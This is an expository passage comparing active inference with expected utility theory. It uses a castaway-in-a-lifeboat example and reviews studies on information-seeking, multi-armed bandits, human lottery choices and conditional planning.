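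The castaway ranks certain fish and certain bread equally, but prefers an even chance of fish or bread to certain bread. This breaks the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which requires fish and bread to stay equally ranked when each is mixed half and half with bread. No utility function over meals can reproduce these choices.

### A coin toss between the best and the worst

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, ask whether an agent should match a desired distribution or only choose acts that tend to lead to desirable outcomes. Their example has three outcomes with desired probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One act always produces the middle outcome, and the other produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The table shows several methods applied to these numbers.

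| Method | Certain middle outcome | Coin toss | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a goal from the desired distribution, then infer the act that reaches it (probability of choosing each act) | 0.33 | 0.67 | Coin toss |
| Planning as inference: average desired probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | Neither |
| Expected utility, with log desired probability as the utility | −1.10 | −1.24 | Certain outcome |
| Active inference, risk only (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.55 | Coin toss |
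| Active inference, risk plus the greatest possible ambiguity (lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.24 | Certain outcome |

The last two rows have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Gottwald and Braun change only the source of the randomness. In one version, the toss puts the world into one of two hidden states, and each state always produces its own outcome. In the other, the hidden state carries no information about the outcome, which adds 0.69 nats of ambiguity and reverses the choice. Gottwald and Braun doubt that a rational planner should consider anything beyond the predicted probabilities of the outcomes.

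The same reversal occurs in the lifeboat if a fishing line replaces the tin. The line brings food by pure luck, with the same probability as the tin, 0.6. Risk is still zero, but ambiguity is now 0.67, so the castaway keeps the ration.

The other way of writing expected free energy, as average surprise under C minus information gain, shows why. Opening the tin reveals what was in it, which counts as 0.67 nats of information gain, while fishing reveals nothing about any hidden state. The castaway therefore gave up the ration in exchange for information about the tin's contents.

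Gottwald and Braun also offer a more charitable reading, in which a spread-out preference describes someone who will settle for a wide range of outcomes. But such a person has no reason to refuse the best outcome when it is available.

### Studying an instrument while the ship goes by

Suppose the boat also has an instrument that can tell whether the seabed below is sand or rock. The castaway thinks each equally likely, has no preference between the two readings, and has no use for the answer. The needle shows the correct reading if they study the instrument, and otherwise swings at random. Studying it takes all their attention, so they drift.

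| Act | Chance of a meal | G with C(eat) = 0.99 | G with C(eat) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the instrument | 0.02 | 4.47 | 6.73 |
| Fire the flare | 0.10 | 4.58 | 6.65 |

When C(eat) is 0.99, the castaway studies the seabed, giving up four-fifths of their chance of eating, but when it is 0.999 they fire the flare. The choice changes at about 0.997.

Settling an even-odds question is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At the first setting, a whole meal is worth 4.6 nats, so the answer is worth 0.15 of a meal, while the flare adds only 0.08 of a meal. Sharper preferences make each answer worth less food, but the values of independent answers add up. If studying a panel of ten such instruments settled ten independent questions, the castaway would fire the flare only if C made eating more than 10<sup>36</sup> times as probable as hunger.

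This behaviour comes partly from the penalty on ambiguity. Firing the flare leaves the needle swinging too much to read, which worsens that act's score. Da Costa and colleagues compare this tendency to the "streetlight effect", in which someone who has lost their keys at night searches under the lamp because they can see there. They present it as a similarity to human behaviour, but searching under the lamp doesn't help if the keys are elsewhere.

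Decision theorists have their own measure of what a reading is worth. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the reading, minus the expected utility of choosing without it:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

Here $y$ is the reading and $a$ is the act. Whether the needle points to sand or rock, the best act is to fire the flare, with an expected utility of 0.10. The value of information is therefore 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. An expected utility maximiser would give up nothing to learn the answer, though they might well give something up to look out for a ship.

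### When curiosity pays

The castaway can do this calculation only if they know which questions matter. Real agents have incomplete models, so a fact that looks useless now may matter later. For example, the castaway may need to know where the seabed is sandy if the boat's anchor holds only in sand.

Expected utility theory can account for possibilities of this kind if the castaway has thought of them. If there is a 0.05 chance that knowing the seabed will later secure a meal they would otherwise miss, the reading is worth 0.05 of a meal, which is still less than the 0.08 they lose by not signalling. The theory gives less guidance on possibilities that haven't occurred to them. The best defence of the bonus is that a general taste for information hedges against those. But the bonus is the same for every even-odds question, however unlikely the answer is to be useful.

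When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from their simulations, their active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, while an agent using Q-learning, which learns the value of actions directly from reward, did not. But a Bayesian reinforcement learner explored much as the active inference agent did, so exploring without reward isn't unique to active inference.

Harder evidence comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers, or arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) compares active inference with two leading methods. Bayesian upper confidence bound picks the arm with the highest plausible payout. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payout from the agent's beliefs, raises any guess below the expected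 payout to that level, and picks the arm with the highest guess. In this comparison, all three methods learned from outcomes the same way and differed only in how they chose an arm.

The simulated agents chose among 10 to 80 arms. In the main tests, every arm gave a reward half the time except the best one, which did so slightly more often. The researchers measured regret, or lost reward, and averaged it over 1,000 runs per condition.

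When the best arm never changed, active inference did better early on and worse later. With 10 arms, it led for roughly the first 10,000 choices. After that, its average regret grew too fast because some agents had become overconfident about a worse arm and kept choosing it. When the best arm changed from time to time, active inference generally won, though its lead shrank as this version of the task became harder. In another version, where all the payout rates changed at each switch, Bayesian upper confidence bound beat the approximate form of active inference and tied with the exact form in one of the easier conditions.

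So curiosity helps in a changing world, where an agent has to keep finding out which arm is best. But active inference was compared only with practical substitutes for perfect expected utility maximisation, which would require working out how much each observation was worth for all later choices. Marković and colleagues also chose the strength of the active inference agents' preferences by checking which values gave low regret.

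Those values are surprisingly low. They correspond to a preferred probability of reward of about 0.55 when the best arm stayed the same and 0.73 when it changed. The researchers' approximate rule shows why. It scores each arm by

$$2\lambda\,\mu + \frac{1}{2n}$$

where μ is the estimated payout rate, n is the number of tries plus two, and λ is the strength of the preference. Compare an untested arm, with an estimate of 0.5, to an arm that has paid out 60% of the time over 100 tries. At λ = 0.1, the untested arm scores 0.35 and the familiar one about 0.12, so the agent explores. With a preferred probability of 0.99, λ is 2.3, and the scores are 2.55 and 2.76. The agent never tries the new arm, even if it is the best.

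This is a problem for the reply that preferences should be sharp. Sharp preferences keep the castaway from trading a ration for a tin, but they also suppress the exploration that makes active inference do well on bandits. (Weak preferences don't make the bandit agents aim for a payout rate of 0.55, because each payout is mostly noise and ambiguity cancels the bonus for varied outcomes.) Torresan and colleagues found a related trade-off in their grid, where the agents that did best learned less about what their moves did.

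Marković and colleagues found that the best strength of preference fell as the number of choices grew. They tried lowering it on simple schedules and letting the agent learn it, but neither solved the long-run problem. An expected utility maximiser needs no such schedule, because the value of information falls as fewer choices remain in which to use it.

### Is expected utility a special case?

Proponents of active inference often describe expected utility theory as part of it. Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, active inference reduces to maximising expected utility when one removes the value of information. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) says that expected free energy "subsumes several special cases", including Bayesian decision theory, which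 result from removing particular sources of uncertainty. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* calls surprise minimisation an extension of utility maximisation.

This is correct as a statement about formulas, but any formula contains the one left after deleting a term. Expected utility plus a bonus for firing flares would also contain expected utility, but that would not be a reason to think it explained more.

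A more general theory of choice describes more kinds of agent, including some that choose badly. An agent that uses the more general theory may therefore choose worse than one that uses the narrower theory. The castaway with the instrument, for example, uses the full formula and eats less often than one who uses only part of it.

Gottwald and Braun think both approaches may be better seen as languages for describing behaviour than as theories that explain it. Economists usually restrict utility functions enough to infer a person's utilities from their choices. If a theorist relaxes those restrictions and lets utility be any log-probability, the two approaches become much harder to tell apart, because either can describe almost any behaviour.

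### Kuhn's tests

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, the economist Kuhn (2025) responds to the special-case claim by testing it on examples its supporters use. Two of the examples use a maze like the one with the cheese, the shock and the cue. In both, the punishment is as large as the reward, and the agent has two moves.

In one version, the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. Proponents of active inference had reported that an expected utility agent does badly here because it assigns no value to information. Kuhn replies that the agent only has to compare whole plans. Guessing gives +1 or −1 with even odds, for an average of 0. Visiting the cue and then taking the reward gives +1 for certain. The expected utility agent therefore visits the cue too, because the information helps it get the reward.

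In the other version, from Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can correct a wrong guess on its second move. Guessing first gives a total reward of 2 or 0, averaging 1, the same as visiting the cue. They want an agent that avoids the gamble and seeks information. Kuhn points out that economists get this result from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of total reward, guessing first has an expected utility of 0.71, and visiting the cue has 1.

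Kuhn's own example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One is 1 kilometre high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.6. The other is 1.5 kilometres high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.4. Failure on either mountain lands the paraglider in a chasm. Both climbs have the same average height reached, 0.6 kilometres, and equally uncertain outcomes, so the active inference agent is indifferent. An expected utility maximiser with diminishing returns prefers the safer climb.

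The maze with no way back is clear evidence against the claim that expected utility ignores useful information. The paraglider example is weaker evidence, because Kuhn bases the active inference agent's preferences on height itself. If the theorist first converts height into utility with diminishing returns, active inference also favours the lower mountain. Kuhn anticipates this but doubts that personal utility functions fit a theory with such physical foundations. That seems too strict, since Sajid and colleagues already calculate preferences from utilities.

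### The bridge through information costs

Kuhn then connects the two theories through a version of expected utility for agents with limited powers of thought. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* gives the usual form. The agent starts with habitual probabilities for its acts, $q(a)$, and pays for moving away from them:

$$\max_{P}\Big\{\sum_a P(a)\,EU(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P\,\|\,q\big]\Big\}$$

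The divergence represents the effort of deciding what to do. At β = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as β goes to infinity it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser. With equal habits and β at 4.6, the castaway fires the flare with probability 0.59. Limited thought makes the choice less reliable, but the better act is still more probable. This agent also prefers the ration to the tin and the flare to the instrument.

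Kuhn applies the cost to outcomes instead of acts, so the agent can shift their probabilities at a price, as the planner did in the swim to the island. For each act, the best shifted distribution is

$$P^*(s \mid a) \propto P(s \mid a)\,e^{\beta U(s)}$$

Kuhn takes the distribution $P^*(s)$ as the agent's goal and assumes it is the same for every act. Replacing utility with this goal turns the problem into minimising risk, $\mathrm{KL}[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,P^*(s)]$. When the agent can see the state of the world, there is no ambiguity, so this limited utility maximiser and the active inference agent make the same choices.

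When part of the world is hidden, the result is Millidge and colleagues' free energy of the expected future, which leaves out ambiguity. This objective favours signalling in the lifeboat, and adding the instrument doesn't change its scores, because the needle is equally likely to show either reading whether or not anyone studies it. The limited utility maximiser therefore fires the flare, while the active inference agent studies the seabed. But the limited utility maximiser also gives up the certain ration for a 0.6 chance of food, whether from the tin or the fishing line.

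When the agent can fully observe its world, the bridge makes active inference the special case instead. It derives active inference from utility maximisation with an information cost by adding an assumption about goals. As that cost goes to zero, the starting theory becomes ordinary expected utility maximisation. When some states are hidden, neither theory is a special case of the other. Kuhn concludes that active inference can represent agents whose utility equals reward, but not the wider range of utility functions that economists use.

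The argument depends on the assumption that the goal is the same for every act. In the lifeboat example the goals differ: at β = 4.6, the formula gives a meal a goal probability of 0.92 after signalling and 0.67 after drifting. If the agent keeps these separate goals, along with the terms that make each add up to 1, and uses its real forecasts for $Q$, the sum reduces to expected utility. Matching begins only when one distribution replaces both goals. Kuhn has shown where the theories diverge, but has not derived one from the other.

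### Hungry students and chocolate bars

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested whether people depart from expected utility in the way active inference predicts, which is a separate question from whether people should. They asked 20 students in Salzburg not to eat for at least three and a half hours before the experiment, had them rate 18 snacks, and used the six in the middle of each student's ranking.

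Each student made 300 choices between two lotteries. A lottery contained one to four snacks, each equally likely to be the prize. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's choices at random and played it out. In half the trials, the lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks, like the choice between certain fish and a tin that could hold either fish or bread. Expected utility theory predicts nearly random choices in these trials, while active inference predicts that people will favour the lottery with more snacks.

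On average, students favoured the longer lists. The researchers estimated how expected utility, the spread of utilities and the variety of outcomes each affected every student's choices. Variety had a significant positive effect for 14 students and a significant negative one for three. Adding variety to the statistical model improved the fit, and there was a 0.99 probability that the model with variety described more people like these students than the model without it.

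Schwartenbeck and colleagues also fitted two full models of choice, one that minimised the divergence from preferred outcomes and one that maximised expected utility. The divergence model fitted 15 of the 20 students better. On trials where it made a clear prediction and the utility model did not, students chose as it predicted 75% of the time. (Two students had no such trials.)

The divergence model's overall lead is less decisive than the totals suggest. One student accounts for about two-thirds of it, even though the researchers used a comparison method that is fairly robust to outliers. The lead also depends on estimating separately how consistently each student acts on their preferences. When the researchers used the same consistency for everyone, the two models' total scores were almost equal, with expected utility very slightly ahead.

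A taste for variety has other possible explanations. A student who isn't sure which snack they will want in an hour may prefer a longer list, or a screen with more pictures may be more attractive. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model can include such a taste, but argue that active inference requires it, whereas a utility theorist adds it afterwards.

The researchers also ran the task with colours to try to rule out an interest in the food itself. Nineteen students chose between sets of colours and then saw a square in one colour from the set they had picked. They tended to choose the sets with more colours. This supports a liking for variety unrelated to eating, though relief from boredom might also explain the result.

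In both experiments, people could choose variety without giving up much expected utility. In the trials designed to separate the theories, the lotteries' expected utilities differed by at most a fifth of the gap between a student's most and least preferred snack. The castaway who swaps a ration for a tin, by contrast, may go hungry. The 2015 model also has no ambiguity term, so the data support a preference for varied outcomes but not the full formula, which has a separate term for information.

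More recent behavioural work doesn't close this gap. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* studies people who make two decisions at once and have to work out which outcome belongs to which. A model that solves this problem by minimising surprise captures their behaviour, but the four models it is compared with have no mechanism for solving it, so the comparison doesn't include an expected utility maximiser that can infer which decision led to which outcome.

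A sharper test would copy the instrument in the lifeboat by offering hungry people an answer they can't use in exchange for part of their chance of food, and varying how much of that chance they must give up. Expected utility theory with utilities for food alone predicts that they will refuse however little they must give up, while active inference predicts that they will accept up to some limit. Active inference would pass a still harder test if the preferences measured in one such task predicted the limit in another.

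## Rescue plans with several steps

In every case so far, the castaway has chosen one act and then found out what happened. A real castaway would keep watch and save the flare until a ship appeared. In standard active inference, a policy is a fixed sequence of acts, such as "wait, then fire", so it can't include an instruction like "fire if you see a ship".

### Two hours and one flare

Suppose a current will carry the boat out of the shipping lane in two hours. In each hour a ship is near with probability 0.125, independently of the other hour. The castaway can see any ship that is near, and looking has no downside. If a ship is near, firing the one flare brings rescue and a meal with probability 0.8, and this time nobody will spot the boat without it. The castaway could instead row for an island, which gives a 0.12 chance of a meal. But they would have to leave at once, before looking around,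 and the spray would ruin the flare.

| Plan | Chance of a meal |
|---|---|
| Fire at an hour fixed in advance | 0.10 |
| Row for the island | 0.12 |
| Watch, and fire at the first sighting | 0.1875 |

The probability that a ship comes during at least one of the two hours is 1 − 0.875², or about 0.234. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives 0.1875.

An agent that counts only food will row if it compares only fixed sequences of actions, but it will stay if it can also consider the conditional plan. Although it maximises expected utility over the plans it considers in both cases, in the first case it considers too few plans.

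Engineers call planning with fixed sequences open-loop. In closed-loop planning, later acts depend on what the agent finds. An open-loop planner can replan after each observation, which often repairs its mistakes. If the castaway stayed, they would fire the flare on seeing a ship in the first hour and otherwise wait, so they would follow the best plan without having considered it. But *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) points out that such a planner still considers only fixed sequences of later acts when it chooses its first act. The castaway therefore rows, and replanning when a ship appears does not help because the flare is already wet.

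The probability that no ship appears is 0.77, so a castaway who follows the conditional plan will probably never fire the flare. Expecting to fire it therefore can't be what keeps them in the boat.

### Deciding the last hour first

Backward induction finds the best conditional plan by starting from the last decision. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, the mathematician Zermelo developed it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. In the lifeboat it takes three steps:

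1. In the second hour, if the flare is unused, the castaway fires if a ship is near. Before they look, this gives a meal with probability 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10.
2. In the first hour, if a ship is near, firing gives 0.8 and waiting only 0.10, so they fire. If no ship is near, they wait, which gives 0.10.
3. At the start, staying gives 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.1875 and rowing gives 0.12, so they stay.

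Conditional plans soon become too numerous to list. With two possible acts and two possible sightings at each of five steps, there are 32 fixed sequences but more than two billion conditional plans. Backward induction requires only 341 separate decisions, one for each history of acts and sightings the castaway might have. Even so, each further step roughly quadruples the work.

### What one look is worth

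The information term in expected free energy can keep the castaway in the boat even if they compare only fixed sequences. Take the sequence "look in the first hour, fire in the second". The look settles whether a ship is near in the first hour, which gains

$$-0.125\,\ln 0.125 - 0.875\,\ln 0.875 = 0.377 \text{ nats}$$

With C(eat) at 0.99, the 0.02 of a meal that this sequence gives up compared with rowing is worth 0.02 × ln 99 = 0.09 nats. The look more than makes up for that, so the agent stays. (This leaves aside anything the flare itself would reveal.)

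The agent makes the right choice for an odd reason. In the sequence it scored, the castaway fires in the second hour whatever they see in the first, so looking doesn't affect what they do. Staying is worthwhile because the castaway can react to what they see, which raises the chance of a meal from 0.10 to 0.1875. At this strength of preference, being able to react is worth 0.40 nats. The 0.377 nats of information are close to this only by coincidence, as two changes to the case show.

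| Case | Worth of being free to react, in nats | Information from one look, in nats | Better choice | Choice using fixed sequences and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.377 | Stay | Stay |
| Flare works only 40% of the time | 0.20 | 0.377 | Row | Stay |
| C makes eating a billion times as probable as hunger | 1.81 | 0.377 | Stay | Row |

A less reliable flare makes a sighting less useful but just as informative. A much stronger preference for food makes a sighting more useful but doesn't increase the information term. As a result, the castaway with the strongest preference for food gives up the better chance of a meal by rowing away.

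Wei gives a general account of this substitution. Following the decision analyst Ronald Howard, Wei defines the value of information as the gap between the best conditional policy and the policy of a naive agent, which plans as if it would learn nothing on the way. Here the naive agent rows, so the gap is 0.1875 − 0.12, or 0.0675 of a meal. Wei shows that an agent using the standard expected free energy predicts the future as the naive agent does, but receives a bonus for information. Wei then uses a bound on the reward this agent loses to show how the bonus can narrow the gap.

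### When active inference maximises reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* establishes when an active inference agent earns as much reward as possible. The agent knows how its acts change the world, infers hidden states exactly, and has preferences proportional to exp(βR), where R is reward. Apart from a constant, the expected free energy of a sequence of acts is then

$$G = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] - H + \text{ambiguity}$$

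where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted states. With a finite number of states and observations, entropy and ambiguity can't exceed fixed limits, whereas the reward term grows with β. As β goes to infinity, which physicists call the zero-temperature limit, the sequence with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. The other terms only break ties.

With one decision, a sequence is a single act, so the standard scheme picks the best act. With two or more decisions, the scheme can fail, as in the castaway's two hours, because the best fixed sequence may be worse than the best conditional plan. As β grows, the 0.377 nats stop mattering and the agent rows.

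A recursive version of the score fixes this. It adds the expected free energy of the next act to the average expected free energy of the acts the agent would choose afterwards, given what it then finds. The proof works backwards from the last decision, where the result for single acts applies. If the agent will choose optimally from its second decision onwards, then at the first it scores each act on that assumption and, for large enough β, picks one with the highest expected reward. The best act followed by an optimal plan is an optimal plan, so the result holds for any finite number of decisions.

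The theorem shows that recursive active inference can reproduce expected utility maximisation when the preference for reward overwhelms everything else. With a moderate preference, the same agent may give up food for an answer it can't use. The result also depends on exact inference, which the published recursive algorithm doesn't generally perform.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

That algorithm comes from *Sophisticated Inference*. "Sophistication" is an economist's term for having beliefs about beliefs, including one's own future ones. A sophisticated agent asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". Its score for an act $a$, given its present belief $b$, is

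$$G(a \mid b) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} + \sum_o Q(o \mid a,b)\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid b_o)\,G(a' \mid b_o)$$

where $b_o$ is the belief it would hold after observing $o$, and $P(a' \mid b_o)$ is the probability that it would then choose $a'$. In the lifeboat, the castaway imagines staying and seeing a ship, which would make firing the best act. They also imagine seeing an empty sea, which would make waiting the best act. The score for staying includes the average over both cases. The procedure resembles backward induction, except that it works on beliefs and also counts information. It also gives the agent's worse later choices some weight, because the softmax rule makes them possible.

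In one simulation, a rat had two moves in the familiar maze, which contained a reward, a shock and a cue that was right 95% of the time. When the researchers made the cue's location slightly unpleasant, a rat planning two moves ahead still went to read the cue and then collected the reward. A rat planning one move ahead stayed in the centre, where it avoided every shock but never got a reward. The comparison shows that planning ahead helps, but the successful rat both looked further ahead and planned conditionally, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

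*Sophisticated Inference* describes this kind of maze as a problem for Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. Kuhn's reply about a similar maze applies here, since the payoffs are equal only for fixed sequences.

The researchers also tested how far ahead the agent needs to plan. In an 8-by-8 maze with shocks at known places, a rat planning three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near its target, while one planning four moves ahead went round it. With five possible moves at each step and 64 positions, there are more than ten billion possible paths when planning four moves ahead. The program evaluates only several hundred of them, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer, because it stops following a path once its probability falls below 1/16.

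This shortcut is risky for a castaway. The 0.125 probability of a ship is above the cut-off, but if it were 0.05 an hour, the search would stop at the sighting and never evaluate firing the flare. The only benefit the castaway would then see in keeping watch would be the information gained.

### Separating curiosity from conditional planning

Nuijten and de Vries designed a maze to test the two ingredients separately. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing at the correct one of two places, −1 for finishing at the other, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. A cue reveals the correct place, but the agent then lands at a random position, so its next move has to depend on where it is. Each method ran for 100 episodes and replanned after every step.

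| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the right place with full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, with information term | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |
| Joint inference about states and acts, with information term | 100% | 98% |
| The same, but with planned acts independent of future states | 100% | 1% |
| Joint inference about states and acts, counting only reward | 0% | 44% |

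The 1% result is the clearest evidence that curiosity is not enough. That agent always obtained the information but almost never succeeded, because its plans couldn't specify how to use it.

The method that scored 98% also addresses a criticism from within the field. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* objects that sophisticated inference and similar schemes rely on engineered search procedures, although the free energy principle suggests that policies should come from inference. Nuijten and de Vries get the same behaviour by minimising variational free energy, provided that the agent's beliefs about its later actions can depend on its beliefs about later states. They present this as a conceptual advantage and leave open whether it reduces computation.

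The method that counted only reward never visited the cue, although doing so can bring a reward of nearly 1 instead of the safe 0.33. This is probably because the model lets planned actions depend on the goal's location even when the agent has not read the cue, so the planner can use information the agent won't have. An expected utility maximiser that could act only on what it had seen would read the cue.

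### A bonus in place of a longer search

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study tasks in which looking doesn't change what the agent is looking at, as when a doctor reads a scan. They prove that in such tasks, minimising recursive expected free energy is the same as maximising expected reward plus information gain, with information gain given a weight of 1. They count each point of reward as one nat, so how much information gain matters relative to reward depends on how many points the designer awards.

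They then compared this agent with one that searched equally far ahead but only for reward. In a task with four possible diagnoses and two imperfect tests, the agent with the bonus was right 97.1% of the time, against 89.2% for the reward-only agent, and earned more reward. When the agents had to find a target hidden on an 8-by-8 grid, the agent with the bonus succeeded 66.5% of the time and the reward-only agent 2.5%. But in an inspection task with eight components, the bonus raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9% and lowered reward from −17.85 to −20.60, partly because the agent ran more tests, each of which reduced its reward. The agent with the bonus also explored too much in a simple task with mild penalties.

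These results fit Wei's account. The agents looked only a few steps ahead, so planning for reward alone could miss the later benefits of a test, and the bonus partly made up for this. If both agents could search to the end of the task, the one planning for reward alone would earn at least as much on average. But long searches take a lot of computing. In the largest version of a task about collecting rocks of unknown quality, with 2,048 possible combinations of good and bad rocks, searching three steps ahead took too much computing, and both agents earned the same reward when they searched two steps ahead.

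Other programs reduce computation by considering only fixed sequences of acts. *AXIOM* samples sequences, keeps the best ones, uses them to adjust the probabilities of future acts, and plans again after each move. This is practical in fast games, but the first move can still be wrong in the same way as the castaway's.

Including another agent's decisions makes the search larger. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursion so that the planner's actions alternate with the other agent's. A castaway could use this method to consider what a lookout would see and whether the ship would turn.

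### Reasoning back from the goal

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, propose a way to reach distant goals with less computation. Their agent starts from an intended state and finds every state from which one move could lead there. It then finds the states that could lead to those, and continues until it reaches its present state. This search identifies which next states would be dead ends, and the agent heavily penalises acts that lead to them. It chooses among the remaining acts by expected free energy. The calculation is fast because the agent records only whether each move is possible, meaning that its probability is above some small threshold.

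One test of the method used a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves balls between towers to reach a target arrangement. The puzzle had 360 possible arrangements, and the agents had 12 moves for each of 100 problems. An agent that preferred the target but looked only one move ahead failed whenever the solution needed five moves or more. An agent that also reasoned backwards solved every problem, including some that needed eight moves or more, and could reason back through 64 moves within milliseconds. In a difficult version of the video game Pong, agents without an intended state managed rallies of at most four hits, while those that intended to hit the ball played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time.

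Friston and colleagues describe the intended state as a prior belief about where the agent will end up. But the calculation only requires supposing that the agent gets there, as in planning as inference, so the castaway can reason backwards from rescue without expecting to be rescued.

The castaway works back from a meal and finds that they must wait with a dry flare, and that the flare must still be dry when a ship is near. Firing at an empty sea is a dead end. This shows how to use the flare correctly, but not whether to stay or row. Rowing can also lead to a meal, so it isn't a dead end, and the method doesn't distinguish a chance of 0.12 from one of 0.1875 if both are above the threshold.

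Friston and colleagues say that the method suits problems with precise goals and well-known transitions. In the Tower of Hanoi, a sequence of moves that can reach the target will reach it. At sea, most plans that could end in rescue will fail, so the castaway also needs to know how likely each plan is to work.
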